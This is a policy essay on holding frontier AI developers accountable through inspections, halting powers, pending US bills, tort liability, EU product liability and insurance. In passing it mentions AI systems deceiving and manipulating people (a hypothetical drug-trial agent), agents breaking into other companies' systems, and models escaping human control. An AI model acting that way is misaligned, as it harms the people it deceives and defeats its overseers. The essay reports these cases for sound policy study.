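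The researchers attribute the small effect of the extra visits to poor targeting. When the regulator's staff chose which factories to inspect, they sent inspectors as often as ten times a year to those they expected to be dirtiest and less than once a year to half of the others. The extra visits were assigned at random and found fewer extreme polluters. In the researchers' statistical model, an inspection that the regulator chose cut pollution three times as much as a random one. That estimate depends on the model's assumptions, whereas the researchers measured the small effect of the extra visits directly in the experiment. A separate experiment in Gujarat, published in 2013, reduced pollution more by changing how private auditors were chosen and paid.

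Inspections in California were random too, and they worked. The two results are compatible because the Californian study compared an inspection with no inspection, while most of the Gujarat factories already knew their inspectors. An owner learns little from another visit if the last one led to nothing. This is a reason not to judge an AI regulator by how many inspections it carries out. Officials would do better to inspect where incident reports, staff complaints or odd test results suggest a problem, and to act on what they find.

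Publicity can spread the effect of one case to companies that nobody has inspected. In 2009 the federal workplace safety agency began issuing press releases about employers whose fines exceeded a cutoff, usually $40,000. Matthew Johnson's *Regulation by Shaming* (2020) compared later violations at workplaces near employers fined just above the cutoff with those at workplaces near employers fined just below it. The two groups of employers had probably behaved much alike, but only the first got press releases. After a press release, workplaces in the same industry within five kilometres had 73 percent fewer violations. Johnson calculated that the agency would have needed 210 more inspections to improve compliance as much as one press release did.

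Johnson's evidence suggests that employers cleaned up because they feared the reaction of their own workers. AI developers have reason to fear this too, because their staff can easily find work at a rival. But those press releases told local people something they would not otherwise have heard, whereas journalists already cover the leading AI companies every day, so a notice that repeats a known incident would probably add little. Officials would have more effect by publishing what outsiders can't see, for instance that a company skipped a test it had promised to run.

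### The enforcement pyramid

In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite proposed a pyramid for deciding how severely to respond to a violation. The regulator starts with persuasion at the wide base, where most cases should end. If the company does not cooperate, the regulator moves up to a warning letter, then a civil fine, then criminal prosecution, and finally suspends or revokes the company's licence. When the company starts to cooperate, the regulator moves back down.

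The pyramid is useful because regulators deal with different kinds of companies. Some will fix a problem when someone points it out, and a regulator that fines them immediately wastes money and teaches them to respond through lawyers. Others will exploit a regulator that relies only on persuasion. Starting gently and escalating lets the regulator treat each kind appropriately without knowing in advance which it faces.

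Ayres and Braithwaite also argued that a regulator needs the middle of the pyramid to make the threat at the top believable. If an agency can only send letters or close a company, the company can ignore the letters because it knows officials will rarely dare to close it. American AI policy has a similar gap between mild and severe measures.

| Step | What it means for a frontier developer | Position in the United States, December 2026 |
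|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | officials test a model and discuss its faults with the developer | voluntary testing agreements with five leading companies |
| Publicity | officials name the company and the violation | possible without a new law |
| Fine | the company pays for each violation | up to $1 million in California |
| Temporary halt | the company suspends a model until it fixes the fault | no AI statute provides for it, but officials have used export controls |
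| Lasting ban | the company loses permission to offer the model | only in proposed bills |

The biggest gap in penalties is between a $1 million fine and a halt that could cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and fines of around $150 million would fill it. Some politicians would add prison for individuals, which frightens people even when their company has too little money to pay a penalty. A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders would ban superintelligent AI, and developers who ignored the rules could get 20 years in prison, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026).

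Moving up the enforcement pyramid step by step is slow, and the approach works best when a violation does limited damage and the regulator will deal with the company again. If a model might help someone release a virus next week, officials should be able to start with the most severe penalties.

### The power to stop a model

A halt works even on a judgment-proof company because it takes effect before the harm. It is also expensive for the company. If the example developer has to withdraw its model for two months, it loses about $167 million in revenue while most of its costs continue. A one-in-five chance of that is an expected loss of roughly $33 million, enough to close the $30 million gap without a fine.

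The threat to halt a model is useful only if officials would carry it out, and for an ordinary violation they probably shouldn't. Without the safety measure, the model's expected harm to the public is about $8 million a month. Halting it for a month would cost the developer $83 million in revenue, a rough measure of what customers would lose. The danger would have to be about ten times its usual level before a halt made sense. A fine is a better response to a developer that refuses to buy the measure, with the power to halt kept for emergencies.

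For several years American legislators moved away from the power to stop a product. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to be able to fully shut down their models. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, found no such requirement in the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York. The EU kept a related power. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and to fine it for refusing.

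In April 2026 Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos, a model that could find thousands of software vulnerabilities by itself, and the White House again considered requiring a review before release. Its June order set up a voluntary review and gave the government no authority to approve or block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). Yet CSIS notes that on June 12 the government used an export-control directive to cut off everyone who was not a US citizen from Mythos and a related Anthropic model, Fable. By October the administration had another, unpublished framework, which Conner's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (2026) describes as effectively a licensing system.

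So the government could already stop a model in practice, but there were no public rules on when it may do so or how a company can object. In July, a bipartisan House bill proposed one such rule, which would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies (Roll Call, *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill*, 2026).

### Two drafts from the autumn of 2026

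In September, Senate negotiators were working on a broader bill. Rozen (2026) outlines it in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*, based on accounts from Senate aides and others close to the talks. Developers of the most advanced models would have a duty of care, which would require them to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of a model it considered unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. States could no longer enforce their own laws on some of the same risks. The negotiators had not decided how much power the government would have, and Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, adds that they had published no text.

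Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other advocacy groups asked for more than this in a September 16 letter to Senate leaders. They wanted binding government standards, mandatory independent audits and freedom for states to go further than Congress.

Anthropic had meanwhile been showing lawmakers its own draft bill, which Politico published on October 16. The draft sets a narrow test for blocking a model. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, the risk must be foreseeable and imminent, and must involve more than $1 billion in damage or the death or serious injury of more than 50 people. The risk must also come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escapes its developer's control.

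| | Senate draft, September 2026 | Anthropic's draft, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who acts first | the government blocks the model | the Commerce Department asks a federal court to block it |
| Role of the court | hears the company's challenge | decides whether to block, without deferring to the department |
| Danger required | "catastrophic risks", not yet defined in public | imminent, with more than 50 casualties or $1 billion of damage |
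| Other ways to stop a model | not known | no other federal body may suspend it |

The example developer would probably pass Anthropic's test even if it refused the safety measure. The harm it might cause is ten times the $1 billion threshold, but few judges would call a 1 percent chance in a year imminent. The thresholds come from California's law, where they define the risks that a company must assess and report. Anthropic's draft uses them for a much more demanding purpose, as a condition for stopping a model.

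Critics focused on the court's role. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, points out that the Commerce Department would have to make its own detailed case in court, separate from anything an independent evaluator had found. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft requires the judge to consider how a block would harm the developer, its users and the public, but does not mention the harm from leaving the model in use. Calvin also thought the draft would probably make a court order harder to get than under existing law, because it would stop state courts and legislatures from suspending a model over catastrophic risk.

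The evidence that reaches the court might also be weak. Developers could choose and pay their evaluators, who would need no licence, though they would have to report an imminent risk within 72 hours. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI predicted that evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and least troublesome audit. The draft would never let the department set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model, so only Congress could tighten the rules.

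*Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a statement answering the critics from Anthony Cimino, who runs Anthropic's federal affairs team. Cimino defended a meaningful test in court, because officials could abuse the power to halt a model, but accepted that "the bar can't be so high that the power never gets used". The company wanted courts to act quickly in an emergency, as they can with urgent workplace dangers. Cimino said it would rewrite the bill's language on state laws and was open to changing the risk thresholds.

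Mowshowitz replied that a workplace hazard does limited damage, whereas some mistakes with frontier AI could be permanent. Even in workplace cases, a court can issue a temporary order before hearing from the employer. Mowshowitz wants officials to take a dangerous model down before arguing about it.

The cost of waiting supports Mowshowitz on this point. Suppose officials see signs that the example developer's model has a 10 percent chance of causing the $10 billion harm within a month. If they are right, each day of delay costs $33 million in expected harm. If they are wrong, each day of a halt costs about $2.7 million in revenue. Stopping the model first therefore has the lower expected cost if officials are right at least 8 percent of the time.

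That calculation leaves out abuse, which Anthropic can reasonably worry about after the government cut off its foreign users in June. A short deadline would limit abuse and still let officials act first. Federal courts' emergency orders ordinarily expire within 14 days if the other side has not had a hearing. A law could let the Commerce Department halt a model for a similar period, after which the halt would end unless a judge extended it.

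### The position in December 2026

*Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported on September 29 that the two parties' lead negotiators, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, expected no committee action before the November elections. Cruz said they did not yet have an agreed bill.

Attention has since moved to three other proposals, which *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compared on December 4. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the three and would set no binding federal safety standards.

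The third, the SAFE AI Act, is a discussion draft and the only one with sponsors from both parties. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies release them or use them internally, which would raise the chance of detecting a violation far above one in five. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost immediately, but most of the other measures would take effect only after 18 months, so until then the regulator would have few intermediate sanctions.

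Congress has passed none of these proposals. Any bill still pending when the new Congress meets in January will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

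## Deciding who pays for harm

Congress has yet to create an AI regulator, but people harmed by an AI system can already sue the company behind it. Tort law, which lets victims claim compensation, does not rely on inspectors, because the victims discover the harm, collect the evidence and bring the case. Compensation grows with the damage, so a company that expects to pay for harm has a reason to take any precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents, even one that no official has thought of requiring.

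This is not enough to change the example developer's decision. The $10 million a year that it expects to save from the safety measure is already based on victims suing, winning and taking everything it owns.

### When lawsuits work better than rules

The economist Steven Shavell set out four tests for choosing between liability and regulation in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984).

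| Test | Liability is better if | Regulation is better if |
|---|---|---|
| Who knows the risk? | the company knows more than officials about the danger and how to reduce it | officials know as much as the company or more |
| Can the company pay? | it can pay for the worst harm it might cause | the harm could exceed what it owns |
| Will anyone sue? | victims can tell who harmed them and have enough at stake to sue | the harm is spread thinly, appears late or is hard to trace |
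| What does administration cost? | harm is rare, so courts hear few cases | checking every company is cheap |

Frontier developers generally know more about their models than officials do, which is a reason to use liability. Weil and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, add that lawmakers can agree on liability without agreeing on how dangerous AI is. A rule that requires expensive precautions costs every company money immediately, while under liability a company pays damages only if its model hurts someone. They compare liability to a carbon tax, which charges polluters for the damage they do and lets them find the cheapest way to reduce it. A tax on AI risk would be impractical because nobody can measure the risk in advance, but a court can measure harm afterwards.

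Their argument depends on companies judging their own risks well. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, warn that the companies most eager to release models may be those that most underestimate the danger. Suppose the example developer could pay for any harm but thought a disaster was ten times less likely than it is. It would expect the measure to save it $5 million a year instead of $50 million, and would still refuse to adopt it.

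The administrative cost of regulation matters less for frontier AI than for most industries because there are few developers to inspect. Lawsuits are expensive too. Stephen Carroll and colleagues at the research organisation RAND estimated in *Asbestos Litigation* (2005) that injured people received about 42 cents of every dollar spent on American asbestos claims.

Shavell concluded that many risks call for both regulation and lawsuits. Van der Merwe and colleagues would choose regulation if they could have only one, but they see lawsuits as a stopgap until regulation is in place and a useful addition afterwards. An industry may find it harder to influence courts in 50 states than a single agency. Regulation also makes lawsuits easier to win, because courts treat breaking a safety rule as strong evidence of negligence.

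### What a victim has to prove

A victim who sues for negligence has to prove that the company was careless and that its carelessness caused the harm. Under strict liability, the victim doesn't have to prove carelessness but still has to show that the company's activity caused the harm.

Courts judge reasonable care partly by industry practice, which is a problem when nobody knows what would make a powerful model safe. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil argues that a developer that ran all the standard tests would probably escape liability if someone bypassed its safeguards and used the model for a huge internet scam. This would probably hold even if its engineers knew the safeguards were weak. In 2024 Anthropic told California lawmakers that a developer should share liability for a catastrophe if its safety plan fell short of best practice and this contributed to the harm. Weil objected that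 following best practice may not make a model safe enough to release.

The company also holds the evidence. Obtaining and understanding it takes money and expert help, although American courts can order the company to hand over documents. The Future of Life Institute (2026), an advocacy group, therefore exaggerates when it calls proof of negligence an impossible burden for victims who cannot see how a developer trained and tested its model. Negligence liability can even discourage a company from studying its risks, because a record of what it knew could help a victim in court.

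Whether courts consider the safety measure part of reasonable care determines which rule gives the example developer more reason to buy it. The table shows how much the company would expect to pay its victims each year.

| Rule | Without the measure | With the measure | Yearly saving | Wealth needed for the measure to pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | $20 million | $10 million | $10 million | $8 billion |
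| Negligence, if courts require the measure | $20 million | nothing | $20 million | $4 billion |
| Negligence, if courts do not require it | nothing | nothing | nothing | no amount is enough |

Buying a safety measure saves a company more under a clear negligence standard than under strict liability, because meeting the standard frees it from all liability. Strict liability gives the company some reason to act even when courts don't know what to require, so it is the better rule for poorly understood risks.

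The second row assumes that a careless company pays for any disaster that follows, which is more favorable to victims than the usual rule. A victim must normally show that the missing precaution would more likely than not have prevented the harm. The precaution here halves the risk, so the chance that it would have prevented a particular disaster is exactly 50%, which is not enough. In a real case, records of how the model got past the company's safeguards might show whether the precaution would have prevented the disaster.

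### How much risky activity to allow

Negligence also doesn't make a careful company pay for the harm it still causes. Suppose a developer already uses the safety measure and could pay for any harm it causes. It is considering a second model that would earn $30 million a year but, even with the measure, cause an expected $50 million of harm a year. The developer would release the model under negligence because it would pay for none of that harm. Strict liability would make it pay for all of it, so it would expect to lose $20 million a year and would drop the plan.

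Weil illustrates the gap with a driver who hits someone with a large car. The court asks whether the driver was speeding or texting, but not whether the trip was worth the danger to others or whether the driver needed such a big car. A court would be similarly unlikely to ask whether a developer should have trained a model at all.

American courts already apply strict liability to activities they consider abnormally dangerous, such as blasting with dynamite and keeping a tiger. Weil wants them to treat the development of powerful, poorly understood AI the same way. After OpenAI's agents broke into other companies' systems, Porcaro (2026) made a similar case in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*.

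Courts may refuse to apply strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities to AI. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that judges rarely add to the list of such activities, and that they usually stop applying this kind of liability to a dangerous object once its maker has sold it. That exception could protect a developer that publishes its model for anyone to download, but a developer that runs its model on its own computers keeps control of it and would find the exception harder to use.

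### The payment limit

Even strict liability fails if the company cannot pay. The example developer would need $8 billion to lose before it broke even on the measure, because 0.005 × $8 billion is $40 million. It has $2 billion, so the other $6 billion would have to come from a parent company that shares the liability or from compulsory insurance. Even with $8 billion at stake, it would break even only if it expected victims to win every time. A developer that could pay the full $10 billion would still refuse the measure if it expected to escape liability in more than one case in five.

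Some developers are now far above the limit. The Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026) that Anthropic was valued at roughly $1.75 trillion at the close of its first day of trading in November. A company of that size could probably pay for a $10 billion harm, so liability gives it a reason to buy the measure. Inability to pay is now mainly a problem with smaller developers and larger disasters. The coronavirus pandemic cost the United States about nine times Anthropic's value, by the estimate Friedman cites.

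Market value also overstates what victims could collect. It is based mostly on expected future profits, and a disaster serious enough to bankrupt a developer would wipe out much of that value before any court reached a judgment. Shareholders would lose their investment but would not have to pay victims from their other savings.

### Making companies pay for near misses

Weil proposes using punitive damages to get around the payment limit. Courts add these damages to a victim's compensation to punish or deter. Under the proposal, a company that caused a small harm would also pay for the much larger disaster that the same behaviour could have caused.

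Weil imagines an AI system that runs a drug trial and can't find enough volunteers honestly, so it manipulates people into taking part. Some of them suffer severe side effects and sue. The company can afford to compensate them, but the case shows that the system will deceive people to reach its goal. A court would add damages for the risk that such a system would have caused a catastrophe.

In the example, the company cannot pay $8 billion of the $10 billion harm. Suppose there are ten near misses for every disaster, and the measure halves both. The measure then cuts the company's annual chance of a near miss from 10 percent to 5 percent. If courts divide the unpaid $8 billion among the ten near misses, the company pays $800 million in punitive damages for each. The measure therefore saves it an average of 0.05 × $800 million, or $40 million a year. Together with the original $10 million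 saving, that makes $50 million, so the company buys the measure.

| Near misses per disaster | Punitive damages needed for each | Amount the company can pay | Yearly saving from the $40 million measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $800 million | $800 million | $50 million |
| 4 | $2 billion | $2 billion | $50 million |
| 2 | $4 billion | $2 billion | $30 million |
| 1 | $8 billion | $2 billion | $20 million |

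The proposal therefore works only if near misses are much more common than disasters. Weil accepts this and would consider requiring government approval before release if near misses turned out to be rare. The most worrying case is an AI system that behaves well until it has a chance to escape human control, because it would give no warning. The proposal is better suited to systems that fail often and clumsily.

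American law would also have to change. Courts normally award punitive damages only for malicious or reckless behaviour, and they have no precedent for basing them on a disaster that never happened. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court indicated that punitive damages should rarely be ten or more times the compensation. An $800 million award would therefore usually require a near miss that caused nearly $90 million of damage. A legislature could remove the need to prove recklessness, but it could not remove the limit on the ratio, because the Court based that limit on the Constitution.

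### Objections to relying on lawsuits

Victims may not know whom to sue. As van der Merwe and colleagues point out, someone whose bank password is stolen may never learn that an AI system was involved. Even the developer may not know that its system caused the harm. Porcaro cites a Reuters report that OpenAI took nearly a week to realise it was responsible for a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. By then Hugging Face had contacted the FBI. Strict liability does not help victims identify the responsible company, because they still have to prove who caused the harm. Some harms, such as damage to an election, may leave no individual with a claim.

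If a criminal uses a model to write a computer virus, courts may decide that the criminal's act relieves the developer of liability, especially if nobody could have foreseen it. AI companies would struggle to argue that misuse was unforeseeable, since they often warn about it themselves. But some courts have protected gun makers even from claims over foreseeable misuse. Weil thinks the comparison with guns is weak, because nobody can make a gun that works for self-defence but not for murder, while AI developers can build safeguards against misuse.

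Those safeguards are harder to maintain in open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and change. The original developer might be liable if someone used a modified version to cause harm. But Weil concedes that liability would not cover an important indirect effect. A published model can help other companies catch up, which may push the leading developers to release their next models carelessly. If one of those models then causes a disaster, its victims could not realistically sue the company that published the open-weight model. A judgment may also be worthless if the developer is abroad and has no assets in the victim's country.

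Courts are also slow. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that a case can take years or even decades, and that most cases end in a settlement that creates no precedent. If a developer that could pay in full expected to do so five years after the disaster, and discounted future costs by 10 percent a year, its saving from the measure would fall from $50 million to about $31 million, so it would refuse to spend $40 million on it. Interest on the damages would restore some of the incentive, and the prospect of a long, expensive lawsuit may itself deter companies.

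Strict liability could also stop useful products. Weil replies that it deters a release only when the expected harm approaches the benefits, which is when society should want caution. But this holds only if the company can collect most of the benefits through its prices. Suppose the second model, which would earn $30 million and do $50 million of harm, also helped scientists make discoveries worth $60 million to everyone else. Society would gain $40 million a year from its release, but the company would drop it under strict liability. This is a better reason to fund research with wide benefits than to excuse developers from paying for harm.

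### European law

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers pay for harm from defective products even if no one proves they were negligent. Member states must apply it to products that companies put on the market after December 9, 2026. The directive treats software, including AI systems, as a product, whether it comes on a device or over the internet. It excludes free and open-source software that people develop or supply outside a commercial activity.

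The victim must still prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the directive eases that burden in several ways:

- A court can order the company to disclose evidence once the victim has presented a plausible claim, and will presume a defect if the company refuses.
- It will also presume a defect if the product broke mandatory safety requirements meant to prevent that kind of harm, or obviously malfunctioned in normal use.
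- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a victim who shows that a defect or causal link is likely can have the court presume it.

The company can challenge each of these presumptions with evidence of its own.

The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property and data. Businesses cannot claim compensation under it, so a bank that loses money when an AI agent shuts down its systems would need another legal basis. A company can escape liability by proving that scientific knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect, although member states may remove this defence. Frontier developers are unusually likely to use this defence because they sell products that even experts do not fully understand.

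The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 to cover claims based on fault. It would have helped victims obtain evidence about high-risk systems and let courts presume, under some conditions, that a company's fault had caused the AI system's behaviour. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Claims outside the Product Liability Directive therefore still depend largely on each country's law.

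National courts are already deciding some cases. *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026) describes a German ruling from June that Google is liable for the summaries its AI system writes above search results. The court rejected the defence that users could check the summaries for themselves.

### American law and proposals

The Trump administration prefers lawsuits to new safety rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and former White House AI adviser David Sacks argue that existing liability law would work better. But Eastland (2026) found few precedents on whether the developer or the user pays when an AI agent causes harm, or on how careful either must be (*Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*). The main federal hacking law requires proof of intent, which is hard to apply to software acting on its own. Weil told Bloomberg that an agent could do something that would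 be a crime for a human "and yet no one could be liable under current law".

On October 7, Representative Lori Trahan released a discussion draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act, which would settle part of the question of who pays. The bill would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, according to Wu (2026) in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*. Developers would be responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care, as Stanciuc (2026) explains in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*. Victims would therefore not have to prove that the developer was careless, which is the hardest part of a negligence case. Under strict liability alone, however, the measure would save the example developer only $10 million a year, so the company would still refuse it.

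Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy have a narrower bill on hacking by AI agents. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) describes Hawley's plan to make companies liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment. Recklessness usually means ignoring a known serious risk, which is harder to prove than ordinary carelessness. Stanciuc describes the test for developers as failing to put reasonable limits on a model's hacking skills, which would be easier for victims to prove.

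Contracts can shift liability between developer and user. Weil and Arnold would generally let companies decide among themselves who pays, except for harm to outsiders, who never had a chance to negotiate. A model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026) would cancel contracts that shift a frontier developer's liability onto other businesses. It would also allow courts to hold the companies involved jointly liable. A victim could then generally collect the full amount from any one of them, and so could still be paid by the developer if the business that used the model was too small to pay.

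State governments are suing OpenAI without waiting for Congress to act. Florida sued in June 2026, and eight more state attorneys general followed on October 14, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026) in Tech Policy Press. The states allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. They also allege that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and either helped with or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with states on policies for the whole industry.

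Suits by attorneys general partly solve the problem that some victims cannot afford to sue or lose too little to make suing worthwhile. They also let states penalize a company for misleading the public without first settling who is responsible for everything a model does. But these suits concern repeated harm to a product's own users, which leaves complaints and chat records that investigators can find. For a catastrophic risk, the same kind of evidence would be available only after the catastrophe.

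## Insurance and shared funds for harms larger than one company can pay

A court cannot collect $10 billion from the example developer, which has only $2 billion. An insurer can charge the company for the whole risk in advance, through a premium due every year whether or not the disaster happens. A fair premium equals the expected payout, so full cover against a 1% annual chance of a $10 billion loss costs $100 million a year. The company's safety measure would halve the chance of disaster and so cut the fair premium by $50 million. The measure costs $40 million, so the company adopts it.

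The company would never choose to buy this insurance, because it expects to lose only $20 million a year without it. The law would have to require the company to buy it.

The insurer also has to know whether the company adopted the measure. If it cannot tell, it charges $100 million either way, and the company saves nothing by taking care. The company also loses the $10 million incentive it had before, because the insurer now pays for the disaster. Economists call this moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when someone else bears the loss. Partial knowledge may not be enough either, because the insurer has to pass on at least four-fifths of the $50 million reduction to cover the measure's $40 million cost.

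Smaller policies have less effect. In the table, the insurance pays first and the company's own $2 billion pays next.

| Cover the law requires | Premium without the measure | Premium with the measure | Fall in the company's own expected loss | Total yearly saving from the measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | nothing | nothing | $10 million | $10 million |
| $2 billion | $20 million | $10 million | $10 million | $20 million |
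| $6 billion | $60 million | $30 million | $10 million | $40 million |
| $8 billion | $80 million | $40 million | $10 million | $50 million |
| $10 billion | $100 million | $50 million | nothing | $50 million |

The company breaks even at $6 billion of cover. These figures assume that victims always win in court. Weil and Arnold point out that compulsory insurance does little if companies escape liability, because premiums then no longer reflect the risk. If victims won only half the time, the measure would cut the premium for full cover by $25 million, and the company would refuse it.

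### When insurers reduce harm

Besides setting a price, insurers can inspect a client, refuse cover unless the client takes certain precautions, and make it pay the first part of any loss. American car insurers set up a research institute that develops safety technology and rates how well cars protect people in a crash. They also lobbied the government to require airbags.

Trout reviewed the research on when such efforts outweigh moral hazard. The last column below applies the findings to frontier AI.

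| | Insurers tend to reduce harm | Insurers tend to fail | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of loss | rare and very large | small and frequent, or slow to appear | the worst losses are rare and very large |
| Cause | accidents | crime and deliberate misuse | both |
| Clients | a few large companies | many small customers | a few large companies |
| Insurer | a specialist, or a mutual that its clients own | a general insurer | no established specialist for catastrophes |
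| Liability law | clear and strict | unsettled, or based on negligence | mostly unsettled |

An insurer can sell policies first and learn from the claims when losses are small, but a single huge claim can threaten the insurer itself. Studies of pollution insurance fit this pattern, as cover for routine pollution sometimes made companies more careless, while cover for oil spills and leaking storage tanks seems to have reduced accidents.

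Competition can weaken insurers' efforts to make clients safer, because an insurer that pays for this work may then lose the client to a rival that offers a lower premium. American Nuclear Insurers does not have this problem because it is the only seller of liability cover for US nuclear plants. It employs nuclear engineers, inspects the plants and adjusts each plant's premium based on the findings.

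An insurer can reduce claims by preventing harm or by helping clients avoid blame, and liability law affects which approach it takes. Strict liability makes avoiding blame less useful. Under a negligence rule, an insurer that covers a whole industry may even prefer low safety standards, since courts use those standards to decide whether its clients were careless.

Insurers also do better with dangers they know to look for. Life insurers plan for epidemics and came through the coronavirus pandemic fairly well, but insurers that covered businesses for lost income had not recognised their exposure and lost heavily. Trout suggests requiring AI insurers to search systematically for new threats, perhaps together with the government.

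### What cyber insurers failed to learn

Schwarcz and Wolff expect AI insurers to repeat the failures of cyber insurers, who have covered companies against hacking for more than two decades without doing much to prevent it. For most of that time companies did not have to report most attacks, so insurers could not tell how common or costly they were. Early policies mainly covered leaks of personal data, because state laws required companies to disclose those. Past claims also did little to help insurers predict new methods of attack. In 2019 and 2020, insurers did not foresee a surge in ransomware, in which hackers lock a company's files and demand payment. Insurers then doubled or tripled many clients' premiums.

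Insurers also struggled to tell careful clients from careless ones. They relied on long questionnaires, which could show that a company used encryption but not whether the encryption was set up properly. A closer inspection might have driven the client to another insurer. Most insurers therefore based premiums on a company's revenue or industry, and a company that spent more on security often paid no less for insurance.

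Many insurers required common protections such as firewalls, but they had little evidence about which worked best. Sometimes they could not learn this even from their own claims, because the lawyers they supplied to oversee investigations did not always want a record of a client's safeguards that victims might use in court.

Schwarcz and Wolff see the same problems in AI. Companies keep many incidents private, few insurers employ people who can examine a model, and experts do not agree on which safeguards to require. Many businesses also depend on the same few models, so one fault could lead them all to file claims at once. Schwarcz and Wolff are more hopeful about risks such as self-driving car crashes, which are visible and may be frequent enough to provide good data.

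Trout replies that cyber insurance has been profitable. The WannaCry and NotPetya attacks of 2017 caused about $3 billion of insured losses, but that year's claims came to only about 32 percent of cyber premiums. Trout attributes the later surge in claims to the pandemic. The profits are good evidence that insurers can price the market as a whole, but they do not answer Schwarcz and Wolff, because an insurer can make money from clients who never become safer.

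Trout argues more convincingly that insurance can limit how much risky business a company takes on. An insurer could charge $50 million to cover the second model from the liability example, even if it knew nothing about the developer's precautions. The model would earn only $30 million, so the developer would drop it. Premiums that ignore precautions can therefore prevent some harm, but they give the company no reason to make the models it does release safer.

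Inspecting clients should be easier for insurers of frontier AI companies than for cyber insurers. An insurer with five clients and billions of dollars at stake can afford to examine each one closely. But closer inspection helps little if nobody yet knows which safeguards work.

### What insurers sell and exclude in 2026

Most AI losses so far have probably fallen under ordinary business policies that do not mention AI. The law firm Jones Day (2026) notes that a cyber or property policy may cover a company whose AI-run logistics system fails and disrupts its supply chain. Courts tend to read unclear wording in the customer's favour, so insurers have a reason to exclude AI explicitly.

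Verisk, whose ISO unit writes policy forms that much of the American insurance industry uses, introduced three standard exclusions for generative AI that insurers can choose to add to general liability policies. Insurers could use them from January 2026, according to Big I's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*. The descriptions below are Verisk's, as quoted in *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026).

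| Form | What the insurer no longer covers if it arises from generative AI |
|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury, such as libel |
| CG 40 48 | personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | bodily injury and property damage, under cover for products and completed work |

Verisk also planned to file exclusion options for small-business and farm policies, according to its *2025 Year in Review*. Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb and Travelers were among the insurers that asked to exclude AI damages, and state regulators approved more than 80 percent of the requests, according to reporting cited in PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In*. By September, thousands of general liability policies carried the ISO exclusion, as Rosanes (2026) reported in *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies*.

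The insurer W. R. Berkley wrote a much broader exclusion for other kinds of policy. Its wording, as given in National Law Review's *The Continued Proliferation of AI Exclusions*, applies even to official demands that a company study or contain the effects of AI. But insurers have no common approach. *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) describes most insurers as still silent on AI, which leaves customers to argue about cover after a loss.

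An exclusion puts the risk back on the company, which encourages care only if the company can pay for the harm.

Catastrophes were largely uninsured even before the new exclusions. Trout says existing policies almost certainly exclude warlike acts, radiological harm and the failure of critical infrastructure, and they limit the payout on each claim. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) argues that private insurers could stretch to cover AI disasters costing in the low tens of billions of dollars, but that larger ones, such as economic collapse or a bioweapon attack, are almost impossible to insure privately.

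### Making developers buy cover

Trout would require a few frontier developers to each carry at least about $2 billion of insurance against named catastrophes. The insurer would need a high financial strength rating and could not be owned by the developer. Requiring every AI business to carry perhaps $100 million of cover, with many exclusions, would mostly rearrange existing policies.

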